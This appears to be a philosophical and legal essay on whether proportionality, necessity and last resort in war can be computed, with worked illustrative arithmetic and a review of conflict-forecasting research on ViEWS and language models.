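Hurka tries to justify national defence while keeping the comparison with ordinary life. He accepts that nobody may kill to prevent the loss of one person's vote in one election, but argues that an invasion is worse in three ways. It takes political rights from millions of people for many years. The invader also threatens to kill anyone who resists, and a threat of death makes even a robbery more serious. People also feel at home in their country and its institutions, and the law often permits more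 force against someone who breaks into a home. Hurka thinks that each of these may be insufficient alone, but that together they justify killing.

This is a reason to think the value is above zero, but it doesn't show what the value is. McMahan also doubts the comparison with a home, because living under a foreign government can be much easier to bear than living with a stranger who gives orders in one's own house.

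Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, questions whether surrender would avoid all loss of life. A state willing to slaughter people to get its way has given little reason to trust its promises, and its victims will find it harder to resist once its army is inside the country. This gives a real government strong reason to hesitate before surrendering, but it changes the question from how much self-government is worth to how likely the invader is to keep its word.

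Lang also considers the reply that an invasion of Ukraine threatens the independence of about 40 million people, which is far more serious than one lost vote. He answers that a war on that scale also kills far more people. He does not think this settles the matter, because long-term domination may damage people's self-respect in a way that the loss of a vote does not.

McMahan's answer comes closest to a calculation. He calls an invasion *lesser aggression* if its aims do not include killing or seriously harming people, and he gives the Falklands War as an example. About 650 Argentine soldiers died in a war over islands with 1,800 inhabitants. He thinks those deaths may have been proportionate, but that 100,000 would not have been. To explain how numbers matter, he splits the harm of killing a soldier into the part to which he is liable, x, and the remainder, y. If the defenders have to kill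 n soldiers, then

harm justified by liability = n × x

harm that needs a lesser-evil justification = n × y

The harm done by the killing grows with every death, while the harm that the invasion would do stays the same, so at some point the killing becomes disproportionate.

Suppose that a death counts as 100 units of harm and that each invading conscript is liable to 30 of them. Only preventing a greater evil can justify the other 70. If preventing the occupation would justify 50,000 such units, the defenders may kill up to about 714 conscripts (50,000 ÷ 70). If the invader sends twice as many conscripts to do the same job, each contributes about half as much to the occupation and so might be liable to only 15 units. That leaves 85 units per death to justify, and the limit falls to about 588 (50,000 ÷ 85).

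McMahan finds it plausible that a larger army can reduce each soldier's liability, but this would reward an aggressor for sending more conscripts. His numbers are also invented, and no observation could replace them with real ones, because nobody can measure how much harm a soldier is liable to. His formulas show why there should be a limit somewhere between 650 and 100,000 deaths but can't be used to find it.

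### When neither option is better

Hurka suggests one reason why nobody can locate the limit. Philosophers are best at weighing two things when they can find a deeper value that both contain, but he finds no such value when weighing self-determination and a national home against death and suffering. He calls these considerations "irreducibly diverse". He thinks people can still judge clear cases, such as the invasion of a large democracy, by intuition, but not the cases in between.

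The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish incommensurability from equality. Suppose a government can either sign a treaty that ends a region's self-government or fight a war that would kill 5,000 people. Ministers who know all the facts think neither option is better. Their planners then find a way to reduce the deaths to 4,950. If the treaty and the first war plan were exactly equal, the improved plan would be better than the treaty. If the ministers still think neither is better, the original options were not equal.

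Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two options in such cases can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, she explains that options on a par differ in kind but lie in the same neighbourhood of value, as a career in medicine and one in architecture might. She includes going to war among the decisions that machines might help governments make.

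Raz holds that reason cannot settle a choice between incommensurable options, so a person may simply choose. Chang thinks that flipping a coin is permissible when options cannot be compared, but that when options are on a par, the options themselves never justify it. A program built on Raz's view could therefore report that either option is acceptable and pick one at random, while a program built on Chang's would have to stop and hand the decision to people when options are on a par.

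Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that when designers combine several objectives into one weighted total, they assume that for any two options, one is better or the two are equal. Such a system would prefer a war scoring 71.3 to a treaty scoring 71.2. In a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, Ruth Chang calls forcing a ranking on options that are on a par a kind of "value distortion".

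Treating the treaty and the war as tied does not help. The treaty would then be tied with both the original war plan and the improved one, so the program would have to treat the two war plans as tied with each other, although the improved one kills fifty fewer people and is otherwise the same.

A programmer could have the system give no verdict when two totals are close, but somebody would have to set the threshold. A language model can also describe a choice as hard, as Wang acknowledges, though it may say the same about an easy one. Testers could check by improving one option slightly and seeing whether the model becomes certain. Wang doubts that present systems could resolve a hard choice as people do, because they would have to revise their own objectives. Few governments would want a system that could decide on its own to give territory more weight.

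Wang argues that a choice can remain hard even when someone knows exactly what will follow from each option. Some philosophers instead think hard choices are hard only because people do not know enough, so a better forecast might reveal that the war or the treaty was better all along. Ministers cannot easily tell whether a choice is hard only because they lack information, since they never know all the facts about a future war.

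### The price implied by a decision

Governments make these trade-offs even if they refuse to say how many deaths a region's freedom is worth. An economist might therefore suggest inferring the weights from their decisions. On this view, if ministers accept 3,000 deaths to keep a region of a million people free, they have shown that they consider its freedom worth at least 3,000 deaths. A programmer could collect many such decisions and work out the weights that best fit them. But economists can derive a consistent set of weights from someone's choices only if those choices are themselves consistent and the person can rank every pair of options.

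Governments may not meet either condition. Suppose the same ministers refuse to fight for a similar region the following year, when the war would kill 2,000 people. Together, the decisions imply that the freedom of a million people is worth both at least 3,000 deaths and fewer than 2,000. The ministers may have been inconsistent, or they may have seen a difference between the regions that the programmer's data left out.

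Weighing lives against freedom at the rate implied by one war can also give absurd results in another. British forces killed about one Argentine soldier for every three Falkland Islanders they freed. At the same rate, the freedom of 40 million Ukrainians would justify killing more than 14 million Russian soldiers. Britain was also trying to deter aggression elsewhere, so nobody can tell how much of the killing was for the islanders' self-government.

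Even a consistent weighting of lives may be unjustified. If a government has always valued foreign lives at a tenth of its own citizens' lives, any system trained on its decisions would learn that ratio. Wang describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, whose engineers adjust the weights for safety, comfort and progress until the car drives reliably in tests. Nobody claims that the final weights are an ethically defensible way to distribute risk.

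### Uncertainty about facts and about morality

So far the ministers have known what each option would do. Hurka distinguishes an objective test of proportionality, which uses a war's actual effects, from a subjective test, which uses the effects that were likely given the evidence at the time. A government that attacks because of convincing but false intelligence might pass the subjective test and fail the objective one. Only the subjective test can guide a decision in advance, whether people or machines apply it.

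Patrick Tomlin, a philosopher who works on proportionality, has argued that it is a mistake to replace each harm with its expected value when judging proportionality. One possible reason is that expected values can hide the kind of harm at stake. Suppose death scores 1,000 and a broken finger scores 10. A man who is certain to break your finger and a man who has a 1 per cent chance of killing you both threaten an expected harm of 10. Yet lethal force can be proportionate to a threat of death but never to a threat of a broken finger, so the two men may not be liable to the same response.

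Lazar has defended combining decision theory with respect for rights, but the values in the calculation must then already reflect those rights. For example, analysts might think there is a 60 per cent chance that a man in an enemy camp is a fighter and a 40 per cent chance that he is a captive. If killing a fighter has a moral weight of 0.2 and killing a captive a weight of 2, the expected weight of killing him is (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 2) = 0.92. Better surveillance could improve the probabilities but not the weights.

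Leaders can also be unsure which moral theory is right. Hurka cannot decide how responsible a state is for deaths that also depend on an enemy's wrongful choices. After the Gulf War, critics said UN sanctions had killed 500,000 Iraqi children, a figure that later research discredited. Defenders of the sanctions blamed Saddam Hussein for not making full use of the UN's oil-for-food programme. Hurka writes that even if everyone agreed on the number of deaths, the sanctions may have been entirely unobjectionable on one view and grossly disproportionate on another.

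A minister who gave each of these views a 50 per cent chance of being right could average them and count half the deaths, but neither view supports that compromise. Averaging also fails if one theory forbids killing any bystander, whatever the benefit. No finite number can represent such a ban, and an infinite one would make that theory determine the result in every case, however unlikely she thought the theory was. A system could instead show her the verdict under each theory, so she could at least see whether the disagreement affects this decision.

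### What a machine can compute without a common scale

As in Sartor's copyright example, a program can discard any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Economists say the other option *dominates* it. Wang describes a study of American liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing organs. They recorded each rule's effects on total deaths, regional fairness and transport, and identified the dominated rules. They left policymakers to choose among the rest.

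Dominance gives the right answer only if the program compares the right effects. On Hurka's view, a war plan that does worse than another on every morally relevant measure should be ruled out even if it would boost the economy. The method can also fail to eliminate very bad options. Wang points out that it cannot rule out eating a piece of cake instead of preventing the Holocaust, because eating the cake is better in one respect.

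A range of weights can narrow the list further. Suppose an invader has seized a region of 500,000 people, and the invaded country's government has these options.

| Option | Deaths | People who regain self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Concede the region | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctions and talks | 500 | 100,000 |
| Limited campaign | 3,500 | 400,000 |
| Heavy bombing | 6,000 | 350,000 |
| Full-scale war | 20,000 | 500,000 |

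The program can reject heavy bombing at once, because the limited campaign kills fewer people and frees more. To compare the others, let v be the number of deaths that would be an acceptable price for restoring self-government to 1,000 people. Each option's score is v times the number of thousands of people freed, minus the deaths. The highest score then depends on v:

- below 5, conceding the region
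- from 5 to 10, sanctions and talks
- from 10 to 165, the limited campaign
- above 165, full-scale war

Ministers who set v at 20 and at 100 disagree deeply about the value of self-government, but both should choose the limited campaign. If their values range from 3 to 30, the program cannot give a single recommendation and should report that. It should also weight deaths rather than just count them, since McMahan would give a conscript and a child different weights. Ruling out extreme values of v, such as zero or 10,000, still takes moral judgement, but the ministers no longer need to agree on an exact figure.

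The calculation also shows why comparing full-scale war only with surrender can mislead. Full-scale war causes an average of 40 deaths for every 1,000 people freed, so it is better than conceding the region whenever v is above 40. But freeing the last 100,000 people causes another 16,500 deaths, or 165 for every 1,000. A government can be justified in starting to fight and still have reason to stop before recovering everything. McMahan reasons similarly about Ukraine in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), arguing that the risk of Russia using nuclear weapons may make it wrong for Ukraine to achieve all of its goals, even though those goals are just.

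## Whether necessity and last resort can be tested by comparing options

A state can choose the least destructive of its war plans and still be wrong to carry it out, because it may not have needed to fight at all. Lawyers address this through the requirement of necessity, and just war theorists through that of last resort. Both requirements involve comparing force with the state's alternatives, and software can rank these quickly once someone gives it a list of them and a measure to rank them by.

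### The legal test in steps

Roberto Ago gave the usual starting point in his report for the UN. If the victim of an attack could "achieve the same result by measures not involving the use of armed force", it has no justification for using force. On Roscini's fuller account, a government has three questions to answer:

1. Would anything short of force stop the attack, such as negotiation, sanctions, police action or, against a cyber attack, technical defences?
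2. Is that alternative reasonably available to this state in these circumstances?
3. If the state has not tried it, can the government reasonably expect that it would fail?

A state does not have to try every alternative before it responds to an attack with force. Lawyers generally expect it to first demand that the attacker stop, but it can skip this if the demand would plainly be useless.

The questions are easiest to answer while an attack is under way. The lawyers Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, whom Roscini cites, see an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are then inadequate. One possible exception is an invader that has stopped fighting but still occupies territory, since it might agree to withdraw. If the attack has not begun, the government has to forecast every answer.

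In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", so a government cannot satisfy it just by sincerely believing that it had to fight. A natural reading is that judges decide for themselves what a reasonable government would have concluded from the information it had. The Court can hardly have meant that they should rely on hindsight, since the law accepts a reasonable expectation that peaceful means would fail.

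Ago's phrase "the same result" is hard to apply when options differ in their chance of success. If talks have a one in two chance of stopping an attack and an air strike has a nine in ten chance, the three questions do not settle whether talks are an alternative to the strike.

### Lazar's comparison of options

Seth Lazar takes up this problem in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), mostly through cases of one person defending himself against another. On the ordinary view, harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by harming the attacker less. Lazar thinks this view needs several corrections.

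Harm to other people has to count too. If a shot at the attacker's leg might also hit a bystander but a shot at the attacker's arm would not, the defender should aim for the arm. The harms also need moral weights, because a bystander's injury matters more than an attacker's.

Necessity also has to depend on the evidence available to the defender. Suppose he kills an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. Lazar thinks the killing was still necessary in the sense that matters, because no reasonable person in the defender's position would have known about the button. If necessity depended on all the facts, almost no killing in self-defence would be necessary, since there is nearly always some way to disable an attacker without killing her.

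His last correction concerns the chance of success. A defender can either disarm his attacker, which would break her rib and has a 0.5 chance of saving his life, or shoot her dead, which has a 0.9 chance. The ordinary view is too strict, because it requires him to disarm her and would do so even if that had only a 0.1 chance of saving him. A rule that always let him choose the most effective option would be too permissive, because he could then kill her rather than break her rib to raise his chance from 0.85 to 0.9.

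Lazar therefore compares the options in pairs. Let I be the harm that an option risks inflicting and A the harm to the victims that it can be expected to avert, both morally weighted. A more harmful option 2 passes against a less harmful option 1 only if

I₂ − I₁ ≤ A₂ − A₁

The first two rows of the table use Lazar's numbers, and the third is an invented case in which the more harmful option passes.

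| Option 1 | Option 2 | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted | Does option 2 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflicts 10, averts 10 | Inflicts 11, averts 10 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Inflicts 10, averts 10 | Inflicts 15, averts 14 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Inflicts 10, averts 10 | Inflicts 13, averts 14 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Several options can pass the necessity test at once. In one of Lazar's cases, the defender can shoot the attacker, disarm her or behead her with a samurai sword. Beheading her is no more likely to work than disarming her, so it fails. Shooting and disarming both pass, and a defender who is reluctant to kill may choose to disarm her, even though shooting is more effective. A program built on this account would return a list of permissible options, and somebody would still have to choose one.

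The options usually include doing no harm at all, and comparing force with that option is the test of proportionality. An option that passes every comparison is therefore proportionate as well as necessary.

War makes the comparison harder. Someone under attack in the street can see the attacker and knows that stopping her will end the danger. Soldiers have to rely on their government's account of whether the threat is real and unjustified, and killing one enemy soldier rarely brings victory much closer. Lazar argues that these doubts give more weight to the harm soldiers inflict and less to the harm they avert. In an extreme case, they could require a state to surrender or to use peaceful means that are unlikely to work. Lazar concludes that anyone who thinks some wars are justified should accept a more permissive standard of necessity in war than in self-defence. A system programmed with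 the self-defence standard would reject almost every war.

### Whether there is always something else to try

Taken literally, last resort means that a state must try everything else before using force. Michael Walzer objected that this would make war morally impossible, because a state can never know that it has tried everything: "There is always something else to do." For example, diplomats can call another meeting, or sanctions can run for another month.

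Few theorists now read the last-resort condition so literally. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, take it to require a considered judgement about whether an alternative has a good chance of avoiding war. On this reading, a state need not try hopeless alternatives, but the condition still does not specify how good the chance must be or how long a state has to wait.

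Eamon Aloyo, a researcher on conflict prevention, would drop the condition altogether. Aloyo (2015), in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, examines four versions of it:

- A state must try every peaceful option first. This fails for Walzer's reason, and because it wastes time on options that cannot work. In *The Last of Last Resort* (2014), an earlier version of the argument, he imagines that state A is committing atrocities with weapons from state B, and that other governments can impose sanctions only on states C to Z. The literal rule would make them do so before they intervened.
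- War must be the only way to achieve the just cause. A government could hardly ever know this.
- A state must give every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success a reasonable time to work. Aloyo thinks this is much better, but it could still require a peaceful policy that kills more innocent people than a war would.
- A state need not try a peaceful option that would be more harmful than war. Aloyo accepts the results of this version but thinks it duplicates proportionality as Hurka defines it, which already requires the least harmful way of achieving the aim.

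Aloyo's main example compares a war with economic sanctions that are just as likely to achieve the just cause but would kill twice as many innocent people. The first three versions all require the sanctions. He thinks that cannot be right, because what matters is how many innocent people suffer and how badly, not whether they die from bombs or from a lack of medicine.

A study by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, which Aloyo cites, makes the example more plausible. It found that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy more than twice as much as major military conflicts did. Part of that difference may reflect which countries governments choose to sanction. Even so, a program that entered zero deaths for every peaceful option would often be wrong.

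Ago's legal test, unlike Aloyo's, depends on whether measures short of force would have achieved the same result, not on whether they would have killed fewer people. If sanctions would work, a state could not lawfully attack instead on the ground that bombing would be more humane.

Walzer also argues for keeping last resort because war regularly brings horrors that nobody predicted. Aloyo replies that a government should include this risk when it judges proportionality and the chance of success. That would be enough if governments made these judgements well. But if they tend to underestimate the harm wars will do, a separate rule requiring them to try something else first may prevent some of the mistakes they would make by relying on a single overall comparison.

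### A rule for when to stop talking

Walzer's problem resembles what mathematicians call optimal stopping, in which someone has to decide when further searching or waiting is no longer worthwhile. A state needs to know only whether the next attempt at peace is worth the delay, so it does not have to try every alternative to force first.

Suppose a strike now would kill S people in total. Talks would succeed with probability q, removing the threat without any deaths. If talks fail, the state carries out the same strike. Delaying the strike for talks has a probability r of causing D extra deaths, for example because the enemy attacks during the talks.

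Expected deaths if the state strikes now = S

Expected deaths if it talks first = (1 − q)S + rD

Talking first is better when (1 − q)S + rD is less than S, which simplifies to

qS > rD

The left side is the expected number of deaths that talks would avoid, and the right side is the expected number that delay would cause. If S is 3,000, q is 20 per cent, D is 10,000 and r is 4 per cent, talks avoid 600 expected deaths and delay causes 400. The state should therefore talk first, even though talks will probably fail.

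This answers Walzer because each failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail. Suppose the government initially sees a 40 per cent chance that its adversary is willing to settle, and thinks a willing adversary would agree in any given round of talks half the time. The chance of success in the first round is then 20 per cent. If that round fails, the adversary is less likely to be willing, so the chance of success in the next round is lower.

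| Round | Chance of success | Expected deaths avoided by talking | Expected deaths from delay | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 600 | 400 | Talk |
| Second | 12.5% | 375 | 400 | Stop talking |
| Third | 7.1% | 214 | 400 | Stop talking |

Another option remains after the first round, but trying it is no longer worth the risk. A state whose adversary was less likely to attack in the meantime would continue for more rounds. At r = 2 per cent, delay would cause only 200 expected deaths per round, and even the third round would be worthwhile.

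The rule can also account for Aloyo's point about sanctions. If sanctions had the same chance of success as the first round of talks but would themselves kill 300 people, the harm from trying them would be 700 deaths and the benefit still 600 lives saved, so the state should not try them before striking.

In this simple form the rule covers only the next step, which can be a mistake. Suppose a first meeting has a 10 per cent chance of producing a settlement, so that holding it would avoid 300 expected deaths but add 400. A government that judged each meeting separately would not hold it. But if the first meeting would raise the chance of success at a second to 50 per cent, meeting twice would lead to 2,110 expected deaths, against 3,000 for striking at once.

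### If the strike does not wait

The rule assumes that the same strike will still be possible after talks fail, and will do no more harm. Aloyo describes how a leader who faces sanctions may realise that war is coming and build up his forces, so that a later war would do much more harm or have too little chance of success to be justified. Churchill thought that the states opposing Hitler could have avoided a great war by risking a small one earlier.

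Let X be the number of deaths the state should expect if talks fail, whether from a costlier strike or from an attack it can no longer prevent. Talks then come first when

(1 − q)X + rD < S

With the same figures as before, X has to be below 3,250. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile if it makes the later strike more than about 8 per cent deadlier. That condition probably wouldn't hold in many real crises, since an adversary that expects an attack can move its missiles or put them underground.

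The fewer people a government expects a war to kill, the less it has to gain from avoiding war. With q at 20 per cent and 400 deaths expected from delay, the state should talk first only if it expects the strike to kill more than 2,000 people. A government that wrongly expects a short and easy war will therefore stop talking too soon.

Something similar happens if a government counts only its own dead, as Richard Posner's rule did. Blanchard and Taddeo discuss the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's worry that autonomous weapons will remove one of the main restraints on leaders, the body bags that come home. Suppose robots do most of the fighting and a strike would kill only 200 of the attacking state's soldiers. By that government's count, even talks that were certain to succeed would save just 200 lives, while delay would be expected to lose 400, so it would attack at once. Blanchard and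 Taddeo reply that a war is no closer to being a last resort because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die, and that leaders who skip the alternatives violate the principle whatever weapons they have.

### What the rule cannot supply

The rule compares only the options on the list. A defender may reasonably be unaware of a hidden button, but a foreign ministry has a duty to look for options it hasn't yet considered. Software could help by simulating many possible settlements, though no search can show that the list is complete. Some options also exist only if people act together. Lazar imagines three people who face three attackers. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing his own attacker, but together they could subdue all three without killing anyone. A program that listed what one government could do alone might likewise miss sanctions that would work only if its allies joined.

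Offering talks can also change both q and r. A frightened adversary may take the offer as a sign that no attack is coming and stand down some of its forces, while a hostile one may accept to gain time. According to Just Security, media reports at the time of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear programme said Israeli intelligence had learned that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a nuclear weapon "under the cover of talks" with the United States. An adversary that knew the rule could also exploit it by making just enough small concessions to keep q above the point at which the state would stop talking, which is about 13 per cent in the example.

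The word "reasonably", which appears in two of the three legal questions, poses another difficulty. Giving an attacker everything it wants would end most attacks, so a program that only minimized deaths might often recommend surrender. Someone has to specify which concessions a state can fairly be expected to make. For example, a victim might be expected to accept inspectors at a disputed port but not to hand over the port. Roscini doubts that programmers can turn reasonableness into code, because it depends so much on context.

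The same word also determines how sure a government must be that talks would fail. In the example, where they have an 80 per cent chance of failing, a lawyer might say that the government could reasonably expect failure and did not have to try them. Under the stopping rule it should still try them, because delay would add fewer expected deaths than talks would avoid. If r rose to 15 per cent and q to 40 per cent, delay would add 1,500 expected deaths and talks would avoid 1,200, so the rule would favour striking. Yet a government can hardly say that it expected talks to fail when they had a 40 per cent chance of success and it never tried them.

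Putting the burden of proof on the side that wants war would bring the rule closer to law and ethics. The philosopher John Lango, whom Aloyo discusses, would require "clear and convincing evidence" that each peaceful plan would fail, be disproportionate or be substantially more awful than war. A program could apply a similar standard by testing a range of values. If q might be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent and r from 2 to 6 per cent, talks would avoid between 300 and 900 expected deaths and delay would cause between 200 and 600. The ranges overlap, so the evidence for striking is not clear and the state should keep talking. This would guard against false precision, but it would also make a state wait in some cases where waiting turned out to be a disaster.

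### Judging necessity at the date of the predicted attack

So far the state has compared its options when it has to choose between them. Grimal and Pollard would instead compare the options as they will stand on the predicted date of the attack. A state could then act in 2021 if a machine predicted that force would be the last resort in 2029. They begin from a US general's statement in July 2021 that AI was helping military planners to look days ahead instead of minutes or hours, and they expect later systems to predict much further ahead.

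In terms of the stopping rule, their proposal combines figures from two dates. By the day of the attack, talks have almost no chance of success and any delay is almost certain to be disastrous, so force easily satisfies the rule. Neither is true eight years earlier. If the state held one round of talks a year, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success over the eight years would be 57 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, since repeated failure suggests an adversary that will not settle, but the true figure is unlikely to be zero.

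Roscini imagines a system that studies a head of state's psychology, erratic behaviour and military strength, and estimates that this leader will sooner or later attack a neighbouring country. Someone could then argue for removing the leader now. Roscini objects that they would be mistaking a statistical probability for a certainty. He adds that even if the attack were certain, a state that used force now would still have to show that it had no reasonable peaceful means of averting it, and the further off the attack was, the more pressure the state would be under to find such means. This second objection is more important, because better forecasting would not remove it.

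In Grimal and Pollard's Europa scenario, the machine calculates that an attack is inevitable unless the state acts. A machine that can forecast the result of using force should also be able to forecast the result of offering a treaty, and it has to make both forecasts before anyone can call force the last resort.

Grimal and Pollard's better argument is that a state should be free to act early if that would do less harm. Churchill's little war is an example, and so is any case in which X is much larger than S. However, this argument depends on comparing harms and does not require assuming that it is already 2029. It would also have to hold when early force is compared with early action that involves no force.

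### The last window of opportunity

A less speculative proposal would let a state strike before an attack is close in time if the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* reports that modern interpretations of imminence are converging on a reading based on the wider context and not only on timing, and that this can justify force in the "last window of opportunity". The lawyer Michael Schmitt defended such a test more than twenty years ago. Under his version, the attack must be almost certain, the aggressor must have irrevocably committed itself, and the victim must need to act immediately to defend itself meaningfully.

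Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, argues against the test in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states that have endorsed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and probably Israel. He contrasts them with the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, whose ministers said in 2019 that Article 51 "should not be re-written or re-interpreted" and condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack. The passages he quotes do not name the test, but it is hard to see how states with those views could accept it.

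Heller also thinks the test would make bad law, and he supports this with two of Schmitt's articles. In February 2022, writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Schmitt listed three essential elements: the adversary's capability to mount an armed attack, its decision to launch one, and the need to act now. In 2025, writing about Israel's attack on Iran, he thought it "not unreasonable" to extend capability to the likelihood of acquiring it in the near term. Heller points out that nobody claimed Iran could already attack Israel with nuclear weapons, so the strikes would have failed the 2022 version. He asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition has to be. Because the terms are so flexible, he expects some states to attack after honestly misjudging an adversary's intentions, and more to use the test as a pretext.

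Schmitt could reply that nuclear weapons are different, because a state that waits until its enemy has one may never get another chance to act. A defence of the Israeli strikes in the legal journal JUSTICE argues similarly that Israel probably would not have had a later chance to remove the threat with less collateral damage, and that no critic has named a credible alternative. But a state that uses force has to show that it had no reasonable alternative, and critics do not have to supply one. Talks between Iran and the United States were also under way, so defenders of the strikes need to explain why those talks were not an alternative.

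The stopping rule does not protect against the danger that worries Heller. Suppose that after a failed round of talks the state can no longer strike, and faces a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 people. X is then 5,000, well above the limit of 3,250, so striking at once leads to fewer expected deaths. Schmitt's test would forbid that strike, because it requires an attack to be almost certain. The arithmetic is therefore more permissive than a legal test that Heller already considers far too permissive. Like Alexy's formula, it would need the law's separate threshold of evidence to be met before any options were compared.

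Writing the test into software would at least make a change like Schmitt's easier to see. A program that used his 2022 definition would have returned "false" for Iran's "capability" to carry out a nuclear attack in June 2025. To get a different answer, an official would have had to edit the definition and enter a number of weeks or months for "near-term". A court or parliamentary committee with access to the program's records could then ask who made the change and when.

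## Whether attack, success and escalation can be predicted

The stopping rule assumes a known chance that talks will succeed, and the expected-deaths example assumes known chances of an attack and a wider war. In a real crisis, someone would have to estimate these chances. Researchers have tried for decades to forecast armed conflict, and they are much better at predicting where a war will continue than where a new one will start.

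### The ViEWS system and its competition

ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts how many people will die each month in conflicts that involve at least one government. It covers every country and, for Africa and the Middle East, makes separate forecasts for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which thirteen teams tried to improve on simple forecasts of these deaths. The teams had data up to April 2024 and had to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They submitted their forecasts before July 2024, so no team could fit its model to the results.

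Nobody dies in 87 per cent of the monthly records for countries, or in 99 per cent of those for the smaller squares. Even where tension is rising, the best single guess is therefore usually zero. That is little help to a government that wants to know about a small chance of a catastrophe, so the organisers asked each team for a full range of possible death tolls and how likely each was. They ranked the entries mainly by the continuous ranked probability score:

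CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the number of people who died, and F(x) is the forecast probability of x or fewer deaths. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of its error.

Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance of a massacre that kills 120 people, and otherwise nobody dies. A forecast that states these odds exactly will score 1.188 on average, and one that always predicts zero deaths will score 1.2, where lower scores are better. The exact forecast is only 1 per cent better, a difference that a single year of results could easily hide.

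In an earlier ViEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a forecast of "no change" everywhere did better on common measures than most of the models. Hegre and colleagues report that even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful. At least two entries in the later competition could not have predicted an outbreak, because they based their forecasts entirely on each country's recent death tolls. Such methods can still score well, since most peaceful countries stay peaceful and most wars continue.

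ViEWS itself relies heavily on recent violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares its forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with what happened. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's map of deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival method called ShapeFinder, which searches for past sequences of deaths similar to the current one, predicted more than seven deaths in 8 squares. A comparison of one border over six months does not establish which method is better.

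A rough map of last year's fighting can help an aid agency decide where to send food, but a government that fears a first attack from a neighbour has no earlier fighting to map.

### Language models on conflict

Most tests of language models on armed conflict also use countries where people are already fighting. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a model receives 60 days of evidence about a country and predicts whether deaths over the next two weeks will be more than 30 per cent above the recent level. The main test countries were Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Deaths rose by that much in 21 per cent of the 310 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 79 per cent of the time. "Escalation" here means a two-week rise in deaths within an existing war, which is much more common than a limited strike that starts a war.

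Older language models did not clearly do better than giving the same answer every time. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) had GPT-4 label the coming month in each of five countries as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, using only what the model had learned in training. For Sudan, GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, but its precision (the share of a label's uses that were correct, averaged over the four labels) was only 19 per cent. That is about a quarter of 75, as it would be if the model had given every month the same label.

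Nemkova (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 across 660 cases from 22 countries in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*. Llama predicted escalation every time for the countries that English-language media cover least. GPT-4o never predicted it for the countries they cover most, and missed all five escalations that occurred there. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones rather than forecasting. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, did better using eleven measures of recent events and no information about which country they came from. It was still far from reliable, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 means no missed escalations and no false alarms.

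### Language models against expert forecasters

AI has become far better at forecasting in general since GPT-4o was released in 2024. Its forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models still trailed the experts, though the models did better on politics than on economics. It projected that models would match superforecasters before May 2027.

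AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner than that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events.

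Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the AI systems competed against "a snapshot, not a live competitor". The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots, then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well.

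| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

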